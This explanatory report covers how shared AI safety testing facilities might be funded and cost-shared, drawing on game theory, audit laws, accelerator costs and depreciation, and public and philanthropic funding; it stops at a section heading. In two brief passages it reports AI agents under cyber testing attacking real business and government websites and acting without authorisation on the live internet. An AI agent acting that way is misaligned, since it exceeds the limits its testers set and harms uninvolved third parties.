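# Funding and cost-sharing for shared AI safety evaluation infrastructure

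## What shared evaluation infrastructure is and why paying for it is difficult

Shared evaluation infrastructure is the computing, secure sites, test suites and laboratories that more than one organisation uses to test AI models for safety. These tests are meant to detect dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and behaviour that a model's developer did not intend. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run many of these tests themselves. Governments and third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not develop) run others, often without owning all the equipment they need.

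Outside evaluators also need developers to give them access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define such auditing as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They report that developers who grant this access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. They propose four levels of assurance, the highest two of which are not yet feasible, and expect costs to rise with the level.

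A shared site could replace some of those one-off arrangements. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes an ideal called double-blindness, in which the evaluator cannot directly access the model's parameters and the developer cannot learn exactly which tests the evaluator runs. According to the paper, secure infrastructure of this kind is possible, but what exists falls short of what engineers could build. The paper describes the remaining work as deciding how much access each test needs and then doing the engineering. The potential funders of that engineering all have reasons to want someone else to pay for it.

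Five organisations often come up in discussions of who might build or use such a site. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. METR, a non-profit in California, measures the length and difficulty of tasks AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, founded in London, specialises in tests for deceptive behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 to work together on safety practices.

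Any of them could be a founder, which helps pay to build a shared facility before it opens, or a later user, which arrives after others have paid. Assume, for illustration, that a facility has 1,000 accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models), costs $60 million to build, lasts six years and has three founders. If the founders split the building cost equally, each would pay $20 million before the first test.

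### Which assets run out and which can be fenced off

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others (rivalry) and whether the owner can keep non-payers out (excludability). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives an example of each combination. An oil reserve is rival and excludable, a private good. A satellite network is excludable but not rival, a club good. Ocean fish are rival, but it is hard to keep non-payers from catching them. A stable climate is neither rival nor excludable, which makes it a public good. The parts of a test facility fall into different categories, and a part's category determines which charges can work for it.

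| Asset | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the owner keep outsiders out? | Charge that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator cluster | Yes at busy times, no when idle | Yes | Price per accelerator-hour, plus a share of the building cost |
| Secure rooms for model weights | Yes, while one developer's model occupies the room | Yes | Booking fee, plus a share of the building cost |
| Published test software | No | No | None at the point of use; grants or a levy |
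| Unpublished test suite | Little, though each exposure risks a leak | Yes | Membership or subscription |
| Biology laboratory | Yes | Yes | Fee per study |
| Cyber test site | The software copies freely; computing and supervision do not | Yes | Fee per test, plus a share of the building cost |
| Expert staff | Yes | Yes | Day rate or retainer |

The cluster is the easiest case to price, but its scarcity depends on when developers want to use it. Suppose that one pre-release test occupies 600 of the 1,000 accelerators for two weeks (again an assumption). That comes to 201,600 accelerator-hours, only about 2.3% of what the cluster can supply in a year, but two developers could not both run such a test in the same two weeks. A price that recovers average costs over the year would not resolve this conflict, so a busy cluster needs either higher prices at peak times or a queue. Some contributors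 will also want to pay with in-kind credits (free or discounted use of their own models or computing) instead of money. Such credits can add to safety compute, the computing capacity set aside for safety testing and research, but they cannot be used to pay builders or biologists.

Secure rooms protect model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Competing developers are unlikely to agree to put their weights on the same machines without strict separation, and nobody can run tests in a room while it is being wiped and inspected between users. Sharing therefore saves less money on rooms than on chips.

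Once an evaluator publishes a test suite, any developer can run it and no one can charge them for it, so the money to write it has to come from somewhere other than its users. An evaluator that keeps the suite private can charge for access, but the suite's value then depends on secrecy, because a developer that sees the questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. A private suite is therefore a club good that loses value as developers see its questions. Double-blind testing of the kind that Bengio and colleagues describe would slow this loss.

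Specialised sites are closer to ordinary laboratories, with benches that only one team can use at a time. A cyber test site, which is a set of simulated networks for a model to attack, has the added cost of containment. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that in 2026 AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites. Better containment mostly protects people who will never use the site or pay for it.

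Staff may be the tightest constraint. The same report cites guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, under which proper evaluation draws on experts in fields from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety. A virologist who spends March evaluating one model cannot evaluate another that month, even with $60 million of hardware. Where no single organisation has the full range of skills, Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing them through subcontracting and consortia.

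Access to almost everything in the table except published software can be limited to those who pay, but the main product of testing, a lower chance of a disaster, benefits people whether or not they pay. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company bears the cost of its precautions and captures only part of the benefit. User fees can recover at most what testing is worth to the user. Where testing is also worth a lot to everyone else, fees alone will leave the facility too small, which is the basic argument for public money or a levy (a compulsory or agreed charge on developers, set by a formula).

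### Waiting for someone else to build

Free-riding is benefiting from something while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose access to the $60 million facility would be worth $45 million over its life to each of two developers, A and B. Suppose also that running costs are zero and that whoever builds the facility cannot or does not turn the other away. Together they would gain $90 million for $60 million, so the facility is worth building. The table shows each developer's net result in millions of dollars, with A's first.

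| | B pays | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 15, 15 | −15, 45 |
| A waits | 45, −15 | 0, 0 |

A does better by waiting, whatever B does. If B pays, A gains $45 million by waiting and only $15 million by sharing the bill. If B waits, A gains nothing by waiting but loses $15 million by paying alone. B faces the same figures, so both wait, nobody builds, and each forgoes the $15 million it would have made by splitting the bill.

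A larger benefit only partly solves the problem. Suppose access is worth $80 million to each developer. Either would then gain $20 million by building alone, which resembles what Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, call a privileged group, meaning actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a good whatever others do. But each would gain $80 million if the other built. Suppose also that the need for testing lasts six years from today and the benefit accrues evenly, at about $13.3 million a year. A developer whose rival builds after a year gains about $67 million, compared with $20 million from building at once itself. If neither builds within 18 months, the remaining benefit falls to $60 million, the cost of building, and from then on neither gains by building alone. In a field where models change every few months, a facility could plausibly arrive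 late because each likely sponsor waited for the other to build, even when each could afford it.

This problem has two obvious solutions. If A can exclude B, B gains nothing by waiting and has to negotiate. This works for clusters and rooms but not for published tests. Where exclusion isn't possible, a rule can require both to pay. A company that would never pay alone may sincerely want such a rule, since it binds competitors too. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois audit law discussed below, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Their support fits this reasoning but is weak evidence for it, because large developers may have expected to comply at little extra cost.

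### Bargaining after the money is spent

Excluding those who don't pay creates a problem that economists call hold-up. When one party has sunk money into something with few other uses, the other party can renegotiate the deal.

Suppose, in the earlier case where access is worth $45 million to each developer, that A builds alone because B has promised to pay $30 million on opening day. By then A cannot recover the $60 million it has spent, and B offers only $10 million. A loses $5 million if it accepts and $15 million if it refuses, so it accepts. Even if the two split B's $45 million gain evenly, B pays $22.5 million, which leaves A $7.5 million ahead and B $22.5 million ahead. Going second is then three times as profitable as going first, so a developer that foresees this has little reason to go first.

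How much this matters depends on the asset. General-purpose accelerators have a market well beyond safety testing, so A can threaten to rent B's half to somebody else. A high-containment biology laboratory, or a room built to one developer's security rules, may have no other customer. Founders should worry most about the parts that are hardest to resell, even when they cost less than the accelerators.

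Hold-up can also happen in the other direction. Once B has spent a year adapting its software and security procedures to A's site, and has an audit due in a month, A can raise the price. The risk is worse for B if A is also a competitor. B's safest response is to build its own site, and when companies do this, the industry ends up with several half-used facilities when one would have been enough.

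The usual protection against both is a contract agreed before construction starts. It can set a buy-in fee, a one-off payment from a later user towards past building costs, with some or all of the money going to those who paid earlier. A natural reference point for the fee is the unrecovered cost, which is the part of the building cost not yet written off over the facility's planned life. For the illustrative facility, this is $40 million after two years if the owners write off equal amounts each year. The contract can also give founders priority access, which means they are served first while the facility stays open to others. Exclusive reservation is a stronger right because it lets founders keep others off some or all of the capacity even when it is idle.

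### Laws and pledges that create demand

These terms are worth little to a founder unless other users join later. Until recently, developers could treat outside testing as optional. By early December 2026, several laws and one political agreement had begun to change that, although they call for audits more clearly than for shared facilities.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to mandate yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor checks whether the developer has met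 the Act's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Such an audit can consist largely of reading documents and examining internal controls, and does not in itself require anyone to run a model on a test cluster.

Under the Act, a developer may insist that the auditor review material on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking, so some of the work will have to be done there rather than at a shared facility. The Act also bars an audit if either the developer or the auditor has a financial interest in the other. On a plain reading, a facility company partly owned by developers could host tests of its owners' models but could not audit those owners.

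People disagree about whether there are enough auditors. CBS News reported that the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, pointed to a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, along with the large accounting firms. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth in auditor capacity among the conditions for their plan, which suggests that they do not think the current supply is sufficient. Accounting firms can plausibly examine a company's controls, but testing a model for biological or cyber risk requires different expertise.

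California has so far worked on the supply of auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, creating a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The signed text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. A CBS News headline from the same day, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, therefore overstates the matter. The law encourages audits by making an audit under the state's standards relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from a model.

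SB 813 gave California until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, but an executive order of 18 September moved the deadline up to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law. Because cybersecurity lapses can count towards losing the new status, a small evaluator might well prefer to rent a secure site rather than build one. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verification organisations inside developers' laboratories. Doing so would draw work away from shared sites.

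The European Union's AI Act regulates models most directly. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Its timetable set these duties to begin in August 2025 and the European Commission's power to fine providers to follow in August 2026. The Act lets providers do the testing themselves, but the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it also calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions. Of all these instruments, the Act gives developers the clearest reason to want computing and test suites, though not necessarily shared ones.

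The nearest deadline comes from a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the end of September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* places the accord within a self-regulatory approach. Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) repeats Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. Because the accord has no legal force, a company that misses a deadline risks little more than embarrassment.

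Four weeks is long enough to sign a contract with an auditor but far too short to build anything, so the first auditors under the accord will have to use the computing, rooms and tests that they or the developers already have. A founder who put up $20 million in December 2026 would be betting on demand in 2028, when the Illinois audits start, and on developers choosing to use outside facilities rather than their own.

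## Estimating what a shared facility costs

The $20 million that each founder would pay covers only the building. If the illustrative facility also costs $8 million a year to run, six years of operation would add $48 million to the original $60 million. The three founders would then pay $36 million each, assuming the facility had no other income. Whether this is good value depends on how much testing the money buys and how long the equipment stays useful.

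### The illustrative budget

Every amount in this table is an assumption, chosen to fit the totals above.

| Budget line | Assumed amount | Does it rise with use? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | $40 million to buy | No |
| Servers, networking and storage | $10 million to buy | No |
| Secure rooms, power supply and cooling | $10 million to build | No |
| Electricity | $1.8 million a year | Yes |
| Maintenance | $1.2 million a year | Slightly |
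| Fifteen operating staff | $3 million a year | In steps |
| Security staff and inspections | $1 million a year | With the number of developers served |
| Test development and upkeep | $1 million a year | With the number of new models |
| Model access | Paid by each user | Yes |

Accelerators are the largest cost and the easiest to check. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) puts the 2025 price of Nvidia's B200, a recent accelerator, at $40,000. A thousand of them would cost $40 million, leaving $20 million of the $60 million total for everything else.

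*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) estimates electricity costs by multiplying the power each chip draws by the price of electricity and by a ratio, typically 1.3 to 1.5, that accounts for cooling and other losses. It sets yearly maintenance at 3% of the purchase price. If each accelerator and its share of a server draw 1.5 kilowatts, the ratio is 1.4 and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for 1,000 accelerators costs about $1.8 million a year. A site that cannot get cheap grid power would pay more. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that gas power for a site with 24,000 chips costs about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would roughly double the bill.

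Security is the least certain cost. Published studies of testing costs mostly cover chips, model fees and laboratory work, so founders would need to ask developers' security teams what rules the secure rooms must meet and get quotes from builders for constructing them.

If a developer brings its model's weights to the facility, the test runs on the facility's accelerators. Otherwise, the evaluator sends requests to the developer's computers and pays per token (a short piece of text). Evaluators cannot always buy more of this remote access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that they often share a single connection with a usage cap, and that some get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release.

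Only electricity clearly rises with each hour of use. The other lines are wholly or mostly fixed, meaning that the owners pay them even if nobody runs a test. The average cost of an accelerator-hour is therefore

(B ÷ L + R) ÷ (8,760 × N × u)

where B is the building cost, L the life in years, R the yearly running cost, N the number of accelerators and u the share of hours in use. A full year for 1,000 accelerators is 8.76 million accelerator-hours. Dividing $18 million ($10 million of building cost and $8 million of running cost) by that number gives about $2.05 an hour at full use. At 60% use, the same $18 million pays for only 5.26 million hours, at about $3.42 each. The second figure is slightly high because idle chips draw less power, but even if the electricity bill fell fully in line with use, an hour would still cost $3.29.

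Running an otherwise idle chip for an hour adds about 21 cents in electricity costs. A facility that charged only this amount would cover about a tenth of its budget. Charging everyone $3.42 an hour would leave chips idle by turning away evaluators whose tests were worth more than 21 cents an hour but less than $3.42.

These figures also leave out the cost of capital on the $60 million. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* uses a baseline rate of 7% a year. At that rate, the building would cost its founders about $12.6 million a year instead of $10 million, and an hour at 60% use would cost $3.92.

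### What tests have cost

The most complete public cost accounts are for evaluations of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs, each an agent's attempt at one task, cost about $40,000, or $1.84 a run.

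Costs varied widely around that average, from $13 per evaluation on the cheapest benchmark to more than $450 on the most expensive, a set of web-browsing tasks. The team did not run one costly model on the web benchmark because it expected a bill of about $20,000. Cost also depends on the software around a model. On the same benchmark, one combination of model and software cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

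The $40,000 leaves out most of the engineering cost. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before they wrote common software for all the benchmarks, and that they built the system for running hundreds of virtual machines from scratch. A shared facility could pay for such work once and spread the cost over many users.

The figure also covers only one run of each combination. An agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a reliable measurement needs repeated runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of published evaluation costs, estimates that running every combination eight times would cost about $320,000. The survey also notes that developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same tests on the same models. Sharing the full results would save money even without a shared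 facility.

Hugging Face wrongly describes a $46,000 total for 242 agent evaluations as an independent reproduction of the $40,000 figure. Both totals are for the same leaderboard, and the $46,000 includes runs its team added later, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). The paper's median of roughly $800 in model fees to test one agent on eight of the benchmarks is more useful for budgeting.

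Cyber tests look cheap per attempt. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and an attempt cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* priced 100-million-token attacks on a simulated company network. An attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI made ten attempts per model, so the total was only about $850 for each Claude model.

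A much higher figure had circulated before AISI published those prices. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) put one attempt by Claude Mythos Preview, a more expensive Anthropic model, at $12,500. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) showed that this estimate wrongly charged every token at the model's output price, although developers charge much less for the text a model reads, and gave a rough figure of a few hundred dollars instead. A facility that budgeted from the first estimate would have set aside perhaps thirty times too much.

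Evaluators complain about cost even though each attempt is cheap, and *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) explains why. The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but newer models do better the more computing they get, so finding the limit of the newest model keeps getting more expensive. Cottier put thorough testing at perhaps millions of dollars a year. This was a rough estimate in a short talk, but later results support both parts of the argument.

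Newer models can make the same tasks cheaper to run. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, a model of similar cyber ability released five months earlier. On tasks that both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, a 45-fold difference at advertised prices. But costs rise when evaluations need more tokens. AISI found that about 8% of its cyber tasks were solvable only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added about the same amount to the success rate, so each equal gain cost twice as much as the last. On AISI's simulated networks, the gains did not level off at limits up to 100 million tokens. AISI cautions that the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

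Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, says the cost per task has risen because models are completing longer tasks. It puts that cost at roughly 3% of what a human would charge for the same work. Testing budgets therefore need to grow with each generation of models, even as token prices fall.

Biology tests have a different cost structure because the main expense is people in laboratories. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the organisers describes a trial run by the research group Active Site. For eight weeks, 153 novices did laboratory tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet. The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the three core tasks. The trial cost $1.9 million, about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year.

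The organiser says that most of those costs are fixed and that adding another model is easy once participants are in place. This makes such trials well suited to sharing between developers. The organiser wants a trial about every six months, which at the same price would cost $3.8 million a year, almost half of the illustrative facility's running budget. The organiser also considers a lack of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than a lack of money.

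Written biology tests are cheaper, though estimates vary. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing one at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The METR account gives about $400,000 for one well-known biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. The second figure is well above SecureBio's range, so a budget for a new biology test needs a wide margin.

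Few of these tests would keep a large cluster busy. One of the heavier public examples, the robotics study *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), used more than 28,000 hours of Nvidia H100 time and spent more than $120,000 on model fees over 50 days. At $3.42 an hour, the chip time would cost about $96,000, but it would use only 0.3% of the illustrative facility's annual capacity. Reaching 60% use would take almost 190 such studies a year. A cluster smaller than 1,000 accelerators therefore makes more sense unless the founders can attract other kinds of customers, such as developers who bring in unreleased models for long tests or researchers who need safety compute all year.

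### How long accelerators last

The facility's cost depends more on its assumed life than on any other figure in the budget.

| Assumed life | Yearly cost | Cost per hour at full use | Cost per hour at 60% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $28 million | $3.20 | $5.33 |
| 4 years | $23 million | $2.63 | $4.38 |
| 6 years | $18 million | $2.05 | $3.42 |
| 8 years | $15.5 million | $1.77 | $2.95 |

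Halving the equipment's assumed life from six years to three adds $1.90 to the cost of an hour at 60% use, while doubling the price of electricity adds only about 34 cents. A fall in use can raise the hourly cost as much as a short life, but the owners can track use every month, and they learn the true life only when the equipment is no longer worth running. The assumed life also determines the unrecovered cost, which after two years is $40 million on a six-year life and $20 million on a three-year life, so founders and later users have opposing interests in which life is assumed.

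*DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracked second-hand prices for two older Nvidia chips. The V100 sold for $10,000 at its release in May 2018 and for $60 in March 2026, a fall of 99.4%. The A100, released two years later at $12,000, had fallen by 84.2% to $1,900. An owner writing off an A100 in equal amounts over six years would by then have valued it at about 3% of its original price, when it could still sell for about 16%, so six years was, if anything, slightly cautious for that chip.

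Experience at a public facility also supports an accelerator life of about six years. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the French supercomputer Jean Zay uses its accelerators intensively for five to six years, keeping them busy 85% to 94% of the time, and then moves them to lighter work. The study assumes a life of 20 years for the cooling system and 25 for the power supply. A facility that writes off its rooms and power supply over the same six years as its accelerators will overcharge early users for assets that later users will still be using.

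Cloud companies disagree about how long chips last because assuming a longer life makes their yearly profits look higher. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* recalls that the investor Michael Burry accused them in late 2025 of stretching chip lives to understate depreciation, and called it fraud. Some in the industry think about three years is right, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The same report says this view lost ground in 2026 because the hourly rent of an H100, a chip launched in 2022, rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August.

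Later figures point the same way but disagree with one another. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in which rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200. Another iXBT report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54% and 143% for what appears to be the same data. The iXBT figures may measure something else, since Asianet Newsable gives 143% as the largest gap between actual rents and a six-year write-off. The direction is clear, but one year of scarcity is weak evidence about 2032, and H100 rents had dropped about 23% early in the same year.

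A chip's market value may also be the wrong measure for a test facility. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that owners can move older chips to less demanding work, and that new data centres typically earn back their cost within a few quarters. A safety facility has no such revenue, and its most demanding work is running the newest and largest models. A chip that still rents well for everyday use may be too slow, or have too little memory, to test those models before a release deadline.

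If the facility has to replace its accelerators after three years, buying another 1,000 at $40,000 each would raise the cost of an hour at 60% use to $4.69. *To Store or To Regenerate?* finds that the price of a given amount of computing falls about 30% a year, so replacing only the original computing power would cost about $14 million and bring the hourly cost to $3.86. Since test workloads are growing, a founder would be wise to plan for an hourly cost closer to $4.69.

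### Owning or renting

Renting avoids having to guess how long chips will last, but the price can change quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for a B200 from $7.15 to $8.50 an hour on 1 October 2026. At $8.50, the facility's $18 million a year would rent about 2.1 million hours, or 24% of what the owned cluster could supply. Owning is cheaper only if the facility uses more than that share.

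Whether owning is cheaper than renting depends on the rental price and how long the chips last. *Какая амортизация GPU?* reports that a B200 rented for just under $5 in January 2026. At $5, owning breaks even at 41% utilization. If the owned chips also lasted only three years, the break-even level would be 64%, and renting would be cheaper for a facility running at 60%.

This comparison slightly overstates the relative cost of owning, because the $18 million includes evaluation staff, security and test upkeep that a renter would also need. It also overstates the cost of renting, since few large customers pay on-demand prices for long. UDN notes that customers who signed fixed-price contracts in the previous two years were paying less than the market rate by August 2026. Such a contract could protect a renting facility from price rises.

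Renting 600 B200s at $8.50 an hour each for the two-week pre-release test described earlier would cost about $1.7 million. Eleven such tests a year would cost more than the whole owned facility. A renter would also have to find 600 chips at short notice, in a building where the developer is willing to put its weights. For the most sensitive tests, that last requirement may determine whether to rent or own, whatever the price. A sensible compromise is to own a small secure cluster for those tests and rent the rest, which also lets founders gauge demand before they buy more.

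### How estimates go wrong

Idle chips can cost money before the facility opens, because they lose value while they wait for a power connection or a security inspection. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* values each idle chip at between $1 and $4 an hour. In one of its cases, going from the low value to the high one raised the effective cost of electricity from $0.62 to $1.85 per kilowatt-hour, while the full range of gas prices changed it by only about 5% either way. At those values, a three-month delay would cost the illustrative facility between $2.2 million and $8.8 million. After the facility opens, capacity will also sit idle in the quiet weeks between bunched releases and when founders do not use what they have reserved.

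Tests become outdated faster than chips. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks in its suite that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded suite as "now nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost all of it. By May, a model had completed both of AISI's simulated networks, including one that no model had solved before. METR also replaced the evaluation software it wrote in 2023 with a free package from AISI.

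SecureBio says that benchmarks typically last a few model generations. If a $2.9 million benchmark stays useful for 18 months, it costs $1.9 million a year, nearly twice what the illustrative budget allows for all tests. Harder tests may also need expensive inputs. Axios reports that one evaluation company would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, to build a harder cyber benchmark. Buying ten could use up the whole yearly allowance for tests. Founders should therefore treat test development as a running cost and keep it out of the six-year building budget.

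A facility that adds security late pays for both the work and the time when nobody can run tests. According to Crosley, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in August 2026, after agents under test took unauthorised action on the live internet, and announced on 1 October that it was resuming most evaluation work. If a similar incident closed the whole illustrative facility for two months, the founders would still owe about $2.7 million in fixed costs.

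Suppose the owners then spent $6 million at the end of the second year on stronger separation between users. This would add $1.5 million a year over the remaining four years. If the extra wiping and inspection also cut use from 60% to 50%, an hour would cost $4.45 instead of $3.42. Most of that increase would come from the lost hours rather than the building work, so founders need to settle the security rules with developers before they decide how many accelerators to buy.

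## Start-up money from governments, philanthropy and donated computing credits

The illustrative facility cannot charge anyone until it opens, so its founders need $60 million from elsewhere to build it. They may also need help covering part of its $8 million annual running cost while they look for users. Governments, foundations and AI companies all pay for safety work without charging those who use it, but their contributions differ in what they can be spent on and how long they last.

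| Source | Pays most easily for | Usual length | Who controls it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government budget | Buildings, secure rooms, permanent staff | One spending period | Ministers and officials | A reorganisation or a change of priorities |
| Philanthropic grant | Staff, new tests, published software | One to several years | The recipient chooses the work, the donor decides on renewal | A few donors change their plans or lose wealth |
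| Donated credits | Model access and computing | Until they expire | The donor sets prices, limits and eligible models | The recipient cannot use them, or they buy less than expected |
| Mixed fund | Research grants | A few grant rounds | An administrator, on terms the partners agree | The fund is too small to build anything |

### Government budgets

A column in Mint puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and that of its American equivalent, CAISI, at $10 million. It adds that AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025, which would last just over three and a half years at that rate. The American figure matches the up to $10 million that Congress allowed in 2024 for setting up CAISI's predecessor. At the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, £66 million is about $88 million, so AISI's annual budget is almost nine times CAISI's.

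Building the illustrative facility would take CAISI's whole budget for six years, and running it would then take 80% of its budget every year. AISI could cover the running costs with about 9% of its budget. AISI is therefore a plausible founder on present budgets. CAISI could become one only if Congress gave it money for the purpose, and it makes more sense as a later user.

The British Budget of 2026 also gave AISI an additional £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives a three-year period for another body's £23 million but none for AISI's money. If the £120 million is spread over three years on top of the present budget, it adds £40 million a year, or about 60%. If it is a single payment, it could pay for a building but not for the staff to run it year after year. Anyone negotiating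 with AISI over a shared site would need to know which it is.

Public money depends on institutions that governments can reorganise. Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the department that housed AISI, and Computer Weekly reports that members of the House of Lords asked what would happen to science and technology funding in the meantime. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, said any organisation like the new department would take 12 months to get going, which he compared to three generations of frontier models. The later increase suggests AISI's funding survived the change. But a budget total would not show whether the reorganisation delayed contracts or hiring, and either delay could set back a facility under construction.

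Governments often release money in stages. UKRI, the main British public funder of research, started two new AI research laboratories with about £8 million each, and the rest of their funding depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. Between them they could receive up to £60 million over six years, plus access to public computing worth tens of millions of pounds, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. Anthemis (2026) describes a similar arrangement at CommonAI, a membership organisation for shared computing. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another public funder, joined as a member and paid £16 million of a £50 million commitment towards a laboratory that tests how efficiently AI systems run. These funding terms would transfer easily to a laboratory that tests models for danger, though none of these laboratories does so.

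Paying a grant in stages limits how much public money is lost if the plan is bad, but a secure room has to be finished before anyone can use it. Suppose a government released $20 million of the illustrative $60 million first. The founders could build the rooms, power supply and cooling for $10 million and buy 200 accelerators with their servers for the other $10 million. The pre-release test needs 600 accelerators, so they would have to rent 400 more. That is close to the mix of owning and renting that already made sense while demand was uncertain, so founders would lose less from staged payments than one might expect with $40 million withheld.

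### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government combined public cash with company credits to fund the AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab's first two tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab therefore uses frontier models more than it tests them, so it is a precedent for how shared evaluation infrastructure could be funded but is not itself such infrastructure.

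The government is contributing £100 million, and the announcement values the contributions from OpenAI and Anthropic at up to £200 million. HM Treasury calls this second sum "AI model credits", but the full announcement describes a mixture of support. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through a biodefence programme. Anthropic is to provide "up to" £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support, with no stated minimum. Google DeepMind offers research collaboration and "will look to provide" access to its models, with no stated value. Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, offers its models and expertise.

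Only a third of the £300 million headline figure is money that the lab can spend on whatever it needs. That third, about $134 million, would pay to build the illustrative facility and run it for six years, with about $26 million left over. A government could therefore fund such a facility without the companies' credits.

The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee. The announcement does not specify who will appoint its directors, how long the credits will last or what happens if a donor withdraws a model that the lab relies on. The government hopes philanthropists will add money later. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees the lab as part of a British strategy of creating AI institutions outside existing departments. Such an institution could keep working while ministers reorganise a department, but it would still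 depend on ministers for its next grant.

### What a credit is worth when its donor sets the price

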